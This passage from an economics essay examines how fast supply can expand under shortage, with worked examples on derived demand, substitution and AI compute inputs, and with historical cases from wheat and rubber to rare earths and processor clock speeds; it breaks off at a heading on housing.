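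In a more general model, McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait to invest until the benefits are twice the cost. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory explained the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines better than the usual rule of investing whenever the expected benefits exceed the cost. Waiting is less attractive if a competitor may take the market first, as Pindyck acknowledges. But the theory implies that a price well above the cost of a new plant, one of the usual signs that producers can't expand, may also be a sign that they don't yet trust the demand.

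They have some reason for distrust, because orders usually swing more than final sales. Suppose a shop and its wholesaler each keep two weeks' stock and sell 100 jars a week. The shop's sales rise to 110 and stay there. The shop orders 130 jars to replace the 110 it sold and raise its stock from 200 to 220. The wholesaler takes 130 as the new weekly rate, so it wants a stock of 260 and orders 190 from the glassworks. The next week the shop orders only 110, and the wholesaler, now overstocked, orders 70. A single 10 percent rise in sales has made orders to the glassworks nearly double and then fall by almost two-thirds.

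This is the bullwhip effect. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997) traces it to four causes: forecasting from incoming orders (as in this example), ordering in large batches, price changes, and competition for scarce supplies. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* measured the last cause in a chain of 73 stores. When supplies ran short, the stores rushed to build up private stocks, which increased the measured bullwhip effect by 6 to 19 percent. A producer far up the chain, such as a maker of factory equipment, therefore has good reason to discount a sudden surge in orders, but it may also discount a real and lasting increase in demand.

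### Ability lost through disuse

A long period of low demand can make an industry less able to expand. Workers retire or change jobs, and suppliers close. Lanier Benkard measured part of this loss in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), a study of the labour Lockheed needed to build each of its L-1011 airliners. Aircraft workers get faster with practice, which normally reduces the hours each plane takes. When Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, the hours per plane rose. Benkard estimated that the company's stock of production experience shrank by about 4 percent a month, so about 61 percent would remain after a year without production.

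Suppose that each doubling of experience cuts the labour per plane by 20 percent. After two idle years, 38 percent of the experience is left, so each plane takes about 37 percent more labour. The same workforce would then build about 27 percent fewer planes than before the pause, even with the factory in perfect condition.

Benkard's figure comes from one aircraft programme, and researchers found no forgetting when they looked for it on at least one other production line. The loss is probably greatest where skilled people do much of the work by hand. It is partly reversible, since workers who have lost practice improve quickly once production resumes. But ten years of weak demand can still leave an industry slower to expand than it was at the start.

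### What contracts and guarantees change

A contract that moves some of the risk to buyers can lead producers to build more even if the demand forecast doesn't change. If buyers agree to cover $2 million of the furnace maker's $3 million loss on each unsold unit, c falls to 1 and F rises to 0.5. The furnace maker then builds 200 furnaces, the median forecast, instead of 173. If buyers covered the whole loss, it would build for the highest demand it thought possible.

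Guarantees can also lead firms to build now instead of waiting. In Pindyck's example, suppose a government promises to make up the difference if the widget price falls below $68. This raises the low price from $50 to $68, so building now is worth $390, slightly more than the $386 from waiting. The promise costs the government nothing if the price rises, but it works only if the firm believes it. Pindyck suggests that stability and credibility may do more for investment than tax incentives. A guarantee from a young company with little cash is worth much less than one from a government or a hyperscaler (a company that builds and runs the largest data centers).

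Prepayment gives a producer money to build with and, like a deposit, discourages duplicate orders. These arrangements help little unless they reach every firm that has to expand. If a glassworks gets a guarantee but its furnace maker does not, the furnace maker may still refuse to expand. Producers also have to consider demand after the rush ends. The OECD reports that American imports of face masks rose more than fifteenfold in three months of 2020 and then fell sharply, so a factory built for the peak would soon have needed other customers.

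### A checklist for one, three and ten years

1. Choose a price and assume that buyers will take everything producers offer at it. Otherwise the result is a forecast of sales.
2. Record current output, idle capacity, and the share that the buyers in question already take.
3. For each input, note how much is available, how much one unit of output needs, and how long suppliers would take to add more. Find the input that allows the least output in each of the three years.
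4. Sort projects into those under construction, those in planning, and those that companies have only talked about.
5. Find out who pays if demand disappoints, and check whether that protection reaches the slowest supplier.
6. Fill in the table below, setting the low and high estimates so that actual output has about a one-in-ten chance of falling outside each.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
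| **One year** | Idle capacity only; new plants open late | Idle capacity, some diversion, and plants due to open | Also better methods and heavy diversion |
| **Three years** | Plants under construction, with delays | Plants under construction and about half of those in planning | Nearly all planned plants, with buyers paying for speed |
| **Ten years** | Producers build cautiously; equipment makers barely expand | Growth in line with the industry's long-run elasticity | Guarantees reach the equipment makers, and growth matches the fastest long expansion in a similar industry |

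## Estimating what buyers will pay and what they can use instead

A supply estimate starts from a price, so a forecaster also has to estimate the highest price buyers would pay. Because demand for an input comes from demand for the finished product, that price depends largely on the customers who buy the product.

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the English economist Alfred Marshall imagined a strike by plasterers that holds up house building. With fewer houses on the market, each sells for a little more, while bricks and carpenters cost no more than before. Builders will offer the plasterers at most the selling price of a house minus the cost of everything else in it. If a house sells for £330 and everything except the plastering costs £280, the limit is £50, even if plastering used to cost £20.

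Marshall argued that a shortage of one input raises its price steeply only if the input is hard to replace. The price rises further if customers badly want the finished product, if the input is a small part of the product's cost, and if the other inputs get cheaper when production falls. If a shortage of plasterers slows building, bricklayers with no other work may accept lower wages, which leaves builders more money for plasterers.

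### The Hicks–Marshall rule

John Hicks later turned most of this into a formula. If the other inputs are freely available at a steady price, then

elasticity of demand for the input = k·n + (1 − k)·σ

Here k, the cost share, is the input's share of the product's total cost. The elasticity of demand for the final product, n, is the percentage by which its sales fall when its price rises by one percent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily producers can replace the input with others. If σ is 0.1, a one percent rise in the input's relative price cuts its use relative to the other inputs by 0.1 percent.

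Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, derives the two halves of the formula separately. When the input's price rises by one percent, the product costs k percent more to make. Competing producers pass this increase on to buyers, so sales fall by k·n percent and producers need k·n percent less of the input. They also use (1 − k)·σ percent less of it in each unit they make. This second reduction is small when k is large, because the product then contains little else that could replace the input.

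If an input costs one unit in a product where everything else costs ten, k is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the input's price triples and producers use as much of it as before, the total cost rises from 11 to 13, or about 18 percent. With n = 1 and σ = 0.1, the elasticity of demand for the input is 1/11 + (10/11 × 0.1), or about 0.18. For a change as large as tripling, the percentages compound, so buyers cut their purchases of the input to 3^(−0.18), or about 0.82, of the old level, a drop of only about 18 percent. This matches the rise in total cost by coincidence.

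This result is slightly too low, because the input's share of cost rises along with its price. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* criticises the usual derivations of Hicks's formula because they treat that share as constant. With a rising share, purchases in the example fall by about 22 percent.

Buyers are usually less sensitive to an input's price when it makes up a small share of their costs, but Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, shows that this is true only when customers can give up the product more easily than producers can replace the input. When producers can replace the input more easily, a smaller share makes them more sensitive to its price.

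Memory is a large share of the cost of a cheap smartphone. *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026) reports that memory chips had come to make up as much as 64 percent of the cost of a low-end phone, and that sales of budget phones were expected to drop 22 percent. At that share, a further 10 percent rise in the price of memory adds 6.4 percent to the cost of the phone, whereas the same rise would add 0.9 percent to the cost in the worked example. *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* (Li, 2026) reports that makers of low-priced devices suffered more than premium brands, as the formula would suggest.

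For AI, n is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared day-to-day price changes among companies that sell access to the same AI model, and found demand elasticities just above one. Customers can switch between those companies easily, so the short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably lower. Over several years it could be higher, because people would have time to find new uses for cheaper AI. The estimate covers only the use of finished models, not developers' demand for training compute, which depends on what they expect to earn from models that don't exist yet.

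The formula can also make buyers look more price-sensitive than they are, because it treats the other inputs as freely available. A company that has filled a building with AI chips can't recover their cost by switching them off. If electricity runs short, it will pay almost any price up to the income the chips would earn, even if it would never have planned a data center around that price.

### When money can't bring more

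People often dismiss a shortage because the scarce input is cheap, which is a good argument as long as a higher price brings more of the input. Electricity, for instance, costs much less than the chips it runs, so a developer with plenty of money will pay more for it. If the price triples, an industry with an elasticity of supply of 0.5 will deliver 73 percent more, and one with an elasticity of 0.1 will deliver 12 percent more. If the elasticity is zero over the period in question, producers will deliver nothing more, and bidding only determines who gets the existing supply.

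In that case, a low cost share makes the price rise more sharply. Suppose buyers in the worked example want 20 percent more of the input and producers can't supply it. The price has to more than double before buyers cut back enough to match the supply, and the extra spending produces no additional units.

Memory chips came close to this case in 2026, when AI companies got more memory partly because suppliers sold less to phone makers. *Could AI Memory Demand Wipe Out Budget Phones?* (Lilly, 2026) describes suppliers giving AI data centers priority over consumer devices. *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reports the resulting fall in shipments of phone processors, and *Smartphone makers cut 2027 shipment targets as memory tightens* (Jie, 2026) reports that phone makers then scaled back their plans for the following year.

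Cost share is an even worse guide to the damage from losing an input. Summers (2013), in *Speech at the IMF Economic Forum*, mocked the idea that because electricity is only 4 percent of the economy, losing 80 percent of it could reduce output by no more than 3 percent. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare electricity with the retailer Walmart. Each has sales worth about 4 percent of American GDP, but a large loss of electricity would do far more harm.

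The cost share works well for small disruptions, but in large ones scarcity raises the share itself. Baqaee (2025), in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, notes that oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, so an oil shock of a given size would have been four times as damaging by 1980.

The damage from a shortage depends heavily on σ, even when σ is close to zero. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) illustrates this by calculating the effect of losing 20 percent of the gas in a simple model of the German economy where gas is 1 percent of spending. The other two rows below apply the same formula to a smaller and a larger cut.

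| Cut in gas supply | Output lost if σ = 0 | Output lost if σ = 0.05 | Output lost if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 40% | 24% | 0.5% |

When σ is zero, cutting a cheap input reduces output as much as the same percentage cut in an expensive one. Raising σ to 0.05 removes most of the loss from a 20 percent cut but less than half of the loss from a 40 percent cut. The 24 percent figure is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because it implies that Germans would spend nearly all their income on gas. Well before then, they would find substitutes that nobody considers at normal prices. Some forecasts of takeoff speed use the same kind of formula, with compute and research labour as the inputs.

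### Forms of substitution

Buyers can replace an input in several ways, some of which don't involve another material at all.

| Form | Beekeepers short of jars | AI developer short of grid power |
|---|---|---|
| Another material | Pack honey in tins | Run gas generators on site |
| A more efficient design | Use bigger jars, which need less glass per kilo | Use chips and models that need less energy per token |
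| Another place | Buy jars on the mainland | Build where the grid has spare power |
| Another time | Keep honey in barrels until the furnace catches up | Pause some work at peak hours |
| Doing without | Sell less honey | Train smaller models or serve fewer customers |

Buyers can always respond to a shortage by doing without some of the scarce good, but they give something up. Marshall observed that people can put less plaster in their houses, and Lilly expects phone makers to lower the specifications of budget phones. A forecaster should count both this response and what the buyer loses.

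People can recover much of the loss from a short interruption by shifting work to another time. In February 2025 a blackout left more than 90 percent of Chile's population without electricity for several hours. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) found that economic activity fell by 35 percent that day, but people made up half of the loss over the following days. If a shortage lasts for years, people have no later period in which to catch up.

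Germany's loss of Russian gas, which had made up 55 percent of its supply, was a longer test in 2022. Moll and two colleagues had helped write an early forecast that a cut-off would reduce output by 1 to 3 percent, while studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted a fall of 6 to 12 percent. Russia shut off the main pipeline completely at the end of August. From July 2022 to March 2023, German industry used 26 percent less gas than in earlier years and households used 17 percent less. The economy still grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

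Some glassmakers switched their furnaces from gas to fuel oil. Chemical companies could import ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, instead of producing it themselves. Production in some energy-intensive industries fell by as much as 20 percent, but Moll and colleagues found little sign that this spread to the rest of industry.

The German case is good evidence that substitution can work quickly, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the whole 55 percent had disappeared. Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with gas from other countries, so total use fell by only about 20 percent. The growth figure also doesn't show how the economy would have done with Russian gas.

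Moll and colleagues also explain why industry leaders often underestimate substitution. An engineer may be right that a particular furnace can run only on gas. But if its owner closes it and customers buy glass from abroad or from a factory that uses less gas, the economy has still replaced some of the gas. Similarly, a data center may need a fixed amount of power for its chips, but the industry can still move work to better chips or other regions.

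### Why substitution takes time

In the first weeks of a shortage, buyers mostly have to use the equipment they already own, which fixes how much of each input they need. Later they can adapt it, and eventually replace it with equipment designed for the new prices. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that found short-run elasticities of substitution between inputs well below one and sometimes very close to zero. These elasticities tend to grow with time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle.

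The effect can be large. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the worked example, purchases fall by nearly half when the price triples, rather than by about a fifth. But time helps only if someone uses it to prepare, and buyers who expect a shortage to pass soon have little reason to redesign anything.

### Looking for substitutes in advance

A forecaster can allow for substitution without assuming that ingenuity will solve every shortage. The best evidence is a substitute already in commercial use, perhaps in a place where the input has always been expensive. The forecaster can then estimate the price at which others would switch to it, how long switching would take, and how much of the input they would save by the date in question. The substitute may also run short if every buyer switches to it at once.

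Past shortages also help in estimating what buyers can use instead. After publishing the early forecast for Germany, Moll and the other forecasters added a collection of historical cases, including China's embargo on rare earth exports to Japan. These cases showed that firms do find substitutes under pressure, but not how often they fail, because the collection contained only successes. A cautious low estimate therefore counts only substitutes that buyers could adopt in time with existing equipment. The middle estimate can add substitutes proven at commercial scale, and the high estimate can add unproven ideas.

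Moll and colleagues describe a check for forecasts that assume almost no substitution. The percentage loss of output is roughly the percentage cut in the input multiplied by the average of the input's share of spending before and after the cut. If Germany lost 30 percent of its gas imports and their share of national spending quadrupled from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, the loss would be about 1 percent. Scarcity alone could cause a 12 percent loss only if gas imports rose to well over half of all national spending. The approximation is crude for such large changes and doesn't work where the government holds prices down, but it can show that a forecast implies an implausible price.

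### A higher cost or a lower ceiling

A price rise slows developers down because those who pay more can buy less, and some people argue that this makes it a bottleneck. But raising the price affects growth very differently from lowering the maximum amount available.

In the worked example, tripling the input's price raised the total cost by 18 percent, so a fixed budget buys about 15 percent less. If the product is training compute, which Epoch AI found to be growing fivefold a year, that shortfall equals a little over five weeks of growth. As long as the price stays at its new level and budgets grow as before, the developer stays about five weeks behind where it would otherwise have been.

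A ceiling limits how much of an input all buyers together can get by some date, however much they spend. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, but the supply of an input that developers can't replace or economise on only doubles each year, then after one year developers have 40 percent of the compute they would have had, and after two years they have 16 percent. The test for a ceiling is whether doubling every buyer's budget would increase the total supply of the input by that date. Doubling only one buyer's budget isn't enough to test this, because one buyer can always outbid the others.

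A high enough price can still stop progress. A maker of cheap phones may find them not worth making if memory becomes too expensive, even when plenty of it is on sale. An AI developer would be in the same position if an input came to dominate its costs or if investors refused to cover the increase. Anyone claiming this kind of bottleneck needs to explain why buyers would give up at the stated price.

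The answer also depends on the date. Once the second furnace was running, the beekeepers no longer faced a ceiling, only a slightly higher cost.

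## Past shortage forecasts that failed

Forecasters have often predicted limits that producers later exceeded or that demand never approached. The five cases here are all failures, so they show how shortage forecasts go wrong but not how often. A forecast can also be right for decades before it fails. The economist Julian Simon famously won a bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich on metal prices, but his win depended partly on the ten years they had chosen.

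| Forecast | Main error | Time the adjustment took |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat, 1898 | Supply judged too low | 15 years to the first commercial plant for synthetic ammonia; a glut after 33 |
| Rubber, 1942 | Supply judged too low, but only by people who ignored the forecast's conditions | About two years |
| American oil, 1956 | Supply judged too low in the long run | 48 years from the 1970 peak to a higher annual output |
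| Rare earths, 2010 | Supply judged too low and demand too high | Two to three years for prices; dependence on China has outlasted fifteen |
| Electricity for the internet, 1999 | Demand judged too high | None, because the starting figure was already wrong |

### Wheat and nitrogen

In 1898, the chemist William Crookes warned in *Address of the President before the British Association* that England and other nations stood "in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". He counted 516.5 million people who lived on wheat bread, supplied by about 163 million acres that yielded an average of 12.7 bushels each. After going through the exporting countries one by one, he concluded that farmers could add at most 100 million acres, enough to feed the growing population until 1931.

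After that, farmers would have to get more from each acre. At Rothamsted, an English research farm, fertilizing with nitrate of soda and other minerals had tripled the wheat yield. Crookes calculated that raising the world average to 20 bushels an acre would take an extra 12 million tons of nitrate a year, nearly ten times what the world was using. Nitrate came from deposits in Chile, which on a generous estimate would last fifty years at a million tons a year. Growing the extra wheat would use them up in about four years. Forecasts that AI developers will run out of training text are also made by dividing a limited stock by growing use.

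Crookes thought famine was avoidable, and he wanted chemists to prevent it by making nitrate from the nitrogen in the air. Extrapolating from a laboratory experiment, he estimated that this would cost £26 a ton with electricity from coal and £5 with hydroelectric power from Niagara, compared with £7 10s for nitrate from Chile. The German company BASF opened the first commercial plant for making ammonia from atmospheric nitrogen in 1913, using a different process.

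In 1931 the world had too much wheat. *The World Wheat Situation, 1930-31* (1931), a review from Stanford's Food Research Institute, found record stocks and the lowest prices since 1894. The Depression and import restrictions explain some of the glut, so it makes Crookes look more wrong than he was. But wheat production outside Russia had grown by about 2 percent a year from 1922 to 1930, twice as fast as population.

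The Stanford figures suggest that chemistry did less to prevent a wheat famine than it usually gets credit for, at least in the 1920s. According to the newspaper report *Debt to Science*, F. O. Bower, the British Association's president in 1930, said that scientists had saved the world from such a famine, mainly through synthetic nitrogen and better varieties of wheat. But most of the growth in wheat production in the 1920s came from planting more land, and new machinery had made dry land much cheaper to farm. The average yield outside Russia in 1930 was 15 bushels, well short of the 20 that Crookes had wanted. His forecast of demand was more accurate. He expected the number of bread-eaters to grow by about 1.1 percent a year, close to the rate of population growth in the 1920s.

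Crookes's main error was about land, and some of the evidence against it was in his own address. He pointed out that Canada's wheat area had grown by less than 500,000 acres since 1884 and that farmers in the United States were adding less land almost every year, and he concluded that good land was running out. But he also reported seven abundant world harvests since 1889, and wheat was very cheap in the mid-1890s, so farmers had little reason to plough more. In New Zealand they made more money from fruit and dairy, and in Algeria from wine. Crookes accepted that higher prices would lead farmers to cultivate their existing wheat land better, yet he treated the extra 100 million acres as the most they could add at any price.

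The chemical solution was much harder to foresee. Crookes knew of no process that fixed more than small amounts of nitrogen, and those processes cost far more than their product was worth. A careful forecaster in 1898 would have included synthetic nitrogen only in a high estimate of supply. The economist Joseph Davis re-examined the whole argument in 1932. According to *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975), he concluded that political and social factors hindered the rise of living standards more than natural or economic limits did.

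### Synthetic rubber in the Second World War

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber (Field, 2026, *The World War II US Rubber Famine*). President Roosevelt appointed a committee to study the shortage, and in September Conant, Compton and Baruch (1942, *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee*) warned of "both a military and a civilian collapse" unless the country acted immediately. The United States had 578,000 tons in stock and expected to import 53,000 more by the start of 1944. Military and other essential needs over the same period, excluding tires for private cars, came to 842,000 tons, which left a deficit of 211,000 tons. Stocks would run out before the end of the summer of 1943.

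The committee meant its warning to prevent the shortage, so the stocks lasting isn't evidence that the warning was wrong. But the committee also made a testable forecast that factories would make 425,000 tons of the two main synthetic rubbers by the end of 1943. It added that delays of as little as 120 days could cut this by more than half.

American companies had made very little synthetic rubber before the war, mainly because hardly anyone would pay for it. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* put the wartime price of Buna-S, the most important type, at 36 cents a pound, while natural rubber had averaged closer to 10 cents in peacetime. The low output was therefore almost no evidence of how much industry could make. The Soviet Union, already one of the world's two largest producers, provided better evidence. The committee complained that American officials had never asked the Soviets for help.

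The government paid for and owned the rubber plants, which removed the risk of building too much. The programme cost as much as the Manhattan Project, according to Conversable Economist's *When Rubber Was the Critical Imported Good* (2026), a summary of Field's work. At Institute, West Virginia, nearly 7,000 people worked around the clock in twelve-hour shifts. The units that turned the ingredients into rubber were running seven months after construction began, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

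The slowest step was making butadiene, a gas that is the main ingredient of Buna-S. Producers could make it from petroleum or from alcohol. Petroleum was expected to be cheaper in the long run, but the petroleum plants were harder to build and used untested processes. The three largest didn't start until 1944, and they consistently produced less than their rated capacity. The alcohol plants all opened in 1943, and in 1944 they made 361,000 tons of butadiene, 164 percent of their rated capacity. By the ratio the committee used for one of its proposed plants, that was enough for about 400,000 tons of Buna-S, or two-thirds of the rubber the country had used in an average year before the war.

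Drivers also had to use less rubber. The committee proposed a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour, which it expected to make tires last nearly 40 percent longer. It also proposed rationing gasoline, though gasoline was plentiful, to cut the average car's mileage from 6,700 to 5,000 a year.

Field disputes the usual story that synthetic rubber solved the problem. Manufacturers had to blend it with natural rubber in almost every product, and in some they couldn't use it at all. The country nearly ran out of natural rubber in 1944. In 1945 officials forecast that an invasion of Japan would exhaust the supply the following year, leaving no way to make aircraft tires. Some responses also came too late to help. In March 1942 Congress subsidised the planting of guayule, a desert shrub that contains natural rubber, but the plant takes four years to mature. The future president Dwight Eisenhower,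 then an army major, had proposed such a subsidy in 1930.

The more serious forecasting error came before the war, when officials overestimated how secure the supply of imported rubber was. By 1942 they had stockpiled only about a year's worth. After imports stopped, the synthetic rubber programme took until 1944 to reach full production, even with government money and priority. A private industry facing the same shortage would probably have taken longer.

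### American oil

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, predicted that American crude oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. M. King Hubbert was a geologist at Shell, and his method was simple. Production of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. If P is output per year, the area under the graph of P over time is the total amount ever produced:

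Q = ∫ P dt

An estimate of total eventual production limits the shapes the production graph can take. Hubbert estimated that the United States would eventually produce 150 billion barrels of oil, of which it had already produced 52.5 billion. Output was still rising, and he expected a long decline as the fields ran down, so the remaining oil allowed only a few more years of growth. His curve peaked in about 1965. When he raised the estimate to 200 billion barrels, the peak moved only to about 1970. The extra 50 billion equalled eight fields the size of East Texas, but most of it was added to the decline, which became longer, with higher output.

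US oil output peaked in 1970, as Hubbert had forecast. The Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* puts that year's output at 3.5 billion barrels, compared with his forecast of 3 billion. He was partly lucky with the date, because his best estimate of total recoverable oil, 150 billion barrels, implied a peak in 1965. The 1970 date depended on an additional 50 billion barrels, which AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* describes as an arbitrary allowance for better technology.

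Still, the limit on American oil production was real. Oil prices rose severalfold in the 1970s, yet American output did not return to its 1970 level that century. Rising prices test supply much better than a period when both price and output are flat. Federal price controls weakened the incentive to drill until 1981, but output stayed below the peak after they ended.

Then drillers learned to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which uses high-pressure fluid to crack rock. This let them extract oil from shale and other dense formations that older wells could barely tap. In 2018, annual American crude output finally exceeded its 1970 level.

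Hubbert counted only the oil that producers could extract with "present techniques", which he said was about a third of the oil underground. He expected better methods to make the decline gentler, but thought any that arrived in the next 10 or 15 years would work too slowly to change the date of the peak. He was right over that period. The mistake was to treat the curve as a permanent limit, and Hubbert's own paper contained a warning against this. Oil production in Illinois peaked around 1910 and declined for about 25 years. Then companies began exploring with seismographs, and by 1940 output had reached a second, much higher peak.

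Nobody in 1956 could have predicted when the shale boom would come. Drillers had been fracturing rock since the late 1940s, but it took decades of experiment and a period of high prices to make shale oil profitable. Hubbert did list a huge quantity of "oil shale", a different resource that must be heated to produce oil. A forecaster could reasonably have left both shale oil and oil shale out of a ten-year estimate. But companies were leaving two-thirds of known oil in the ground, which was a reason to give a fifty-year estimate a very wide range.

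### The rare-earth scare

Rare earths are seventeen metals used in magnets, lamps and oil refining. In 2010 China, which produced about 95 percent of the world's supply, cut its exports. Prices rose, some more than tenfold by the middle of 2011. Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust* quotes a warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, that rebuilding an American supply chain "may take up to 15 years".

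Erickson (2019) reproduces an analysis from the time of the rare earth scare that cites Dacha, a company that invested in stockpiles of the metals. Dacha expected tight supplies of three rare earths used in lighting within 12 to 18 months. It also expected "little to no" response from producers to higher prices, because these elements make up such a small part of the ore. Dacha stood to gain from high prices, but its argument was reasonable, since a mine has to process much more rock to get slightly more of a scarce element.

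Buyers of rare earths were more flexible than the shortage forecasts assumed. Refiners, whose catalysts had accounted for 16 percent of demand in 2010, switched to catalysts with less lanthanum. Magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. New supply followed when Molycorp reopened a mothballed mine in California and the Australian company Lynas started production. By 2013 most of the price rise had disappeared. Gizmodo reported that Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who advised the Defense Department on rare earths, thought there might not have been a crisis at all.

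Much of this was visible in advance. Mines outside China had produced little because Chinese rare earths were cheap, and at least one deposit, at a closed mine in California, was ready to reopen. Some of the largest users, such as refiners, could also use less. The price spike was good evidence of a shortage in 2010 and 2011, but not of how long it would last.

China abolished its quotas at the start of 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but Ferris (2015), in *5 Years After Crisis, U.S. Remains Dependent on China's Rare Earth Elements*, found that the United States still depended on Chinese supplies. Molycorp had built new processing plants, which the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements in National Defense* describes, but it went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. Its bankruptcy gave investors reason to be wary of building mines in response to another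 scare. China has since introduced export licences, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Flexibility and Failure* warns that it could use them to cut off supplies at any time. The forecast of a lasting shortage proved wrong within about three years, but a new supply chain may take longer to build than the estimate of up to 15 years.

### Electricity for the internet

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" in Forbes (reprinted in Mills and Lovins 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). According to American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo*, they estimated that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8 percent of American electricity demand. Including other computers and the manufacture of computers and chips raised their estimate to 13 percent. They thought it reasonable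 to expect the digital economy to use half the country's electricity within a decade.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the calculation that year and found some items more than ten times too high. In their memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), they used measured data where they could and cut the estimate for the internet to about an eighth of the original, or roughly 1 percent of American electricity demand. In a 2002 study, the research organisation RAND called the projection of 50 percent completely implausible, even over twenty years. RAND's own projection for office and communications equipment was less than about 5 percent, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting*.

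In 2010 data centers used about 2 percent of American electricity, according to the National Association of State Energy Officials (NASEO, 2026). That figure excludes computers in homes and offices, so it isn't a direct test of the forecast, but no plausible addition for them would bring it near half.

Readers in 1999 could have found the problem with simple arithmetic. Dividing 290 billion kilowatt-hours by 100 million devices gives 2,900 each, as if every device and its share of the network drew 330 watts day and night. If all other uses stayed level, digital equipment could reach half of total electricity use only if national consumption rose by about three-quarters in ten years, or nearly 6 percent a year. There was no sign of such growth. Koomey notes in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the previous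 four years, although the economy grew faster. Savings elsewhere could have hidden an increase from the internet, but the slower growth should have prompted people to ask for measurements.

The claim had consequences anyway. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, says that senior officials believed such forecasts and that companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants. Lovins is not a neutral source, since he had argued with Mills at the time, and deregulated power markets also encouraged the building boom. Still, a demand-side error this large can waste money if investors act on it. Forecasts can also underestimate demand, as with those that AI developers would soon be unable to afford more compute.

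Lovins sees the same mistake in current forecasts of AI's electricity use, but the comparison has limits. Huber and Mills started from a wrong figure for how much electricity computers were using in 1999. Lovins accepts that data centers used about 4.5 percent of American grid electricity in 2024, and the argument now is about how fast that share will grow.

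## Past bottlenecks that held

Some bottlenecks have lasted for decades. Heat stopped processor clock speeds from rising, and local rules do much to keep housing scarce in expensive American cities. Makers of artillery shells and builders of nuclear reactors had few orders for years and couldn't deliver on time when orders returned.

### Clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second, and for decades raising it was a reliable way to make computers faster. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues) lists a top speed of 740,000 cycles a second for Intel's first microprocessor, introduced in 1971. By 2001 Intel's chips had reached 2 billion cycles a second, or 2 gigahertz, according to KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall*. If that growth of about 30 percent a year had continued, chips would have passed 1,000 gigahertz by 2025, but the fastest desktop chips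 now reach about 6 gigahertz, and only briefly.

The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Each new generation of chips had transistors about 1.4 times smaller in each direction. C and V fell by that factor and f rose by it, so the power per transistor halved. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, and the chip ran no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and *Computing beyond Moore's Law* dates its end to 2004. By then designers could barely lower the voltage any further, because very small transistors leak current. If V stays the same, the changes in C and f cancel out. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, and fitting in twice as many doubles the heat.

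Tom's Hardware's *The Mother of All CPU Charts 2005/2006* reported that the clock-speed race had practically stopped, with some chips rated at 130 watts. The limit was on supply, since buyers would have taken faster chips, and spending more money did little to overcome it. Enthusiasts who cool processors with liquid nitrogen or helium have reached only about 9 gigahertz. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also named power as the main reason for the slowdown.

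Intel overestimated supply by expecting to keep raising clock speeds. KubeDojo's timeline lists a warning published in 1999 that rising clock speeds were making chips too hot, yet in 2000 Intel launched a design meant to push speeds higher. In May 2004 it cancelled the next chips in that line. A year later, Intel and its rival AMD were both selling desktop chips with two processors, or cores.

Two slower cores can do more work than one fast core for the same power. Within limits, designers can lower the voltage in step with the clock speed, so power falls with the cube of the speed. A core running at 80 percent of full speed uses about 51 percent of the power. Two of them use about as much power as one core at full speed and can do 60 percent more work if the program divides neatly between them. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more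 than ten times faster.

Someone who predicted in 2003 that clock speeds would stall would have been right, but wrong to conclude that progress in computing would stall too. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) plotted 9,161 results from a standard processor test and found steady gains between 2017 and 2024. The stall hurt AI less than most uses of computers because training an AI model consists mostly of multiplications that chips can do in parallel.

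### Housing in expensive cities

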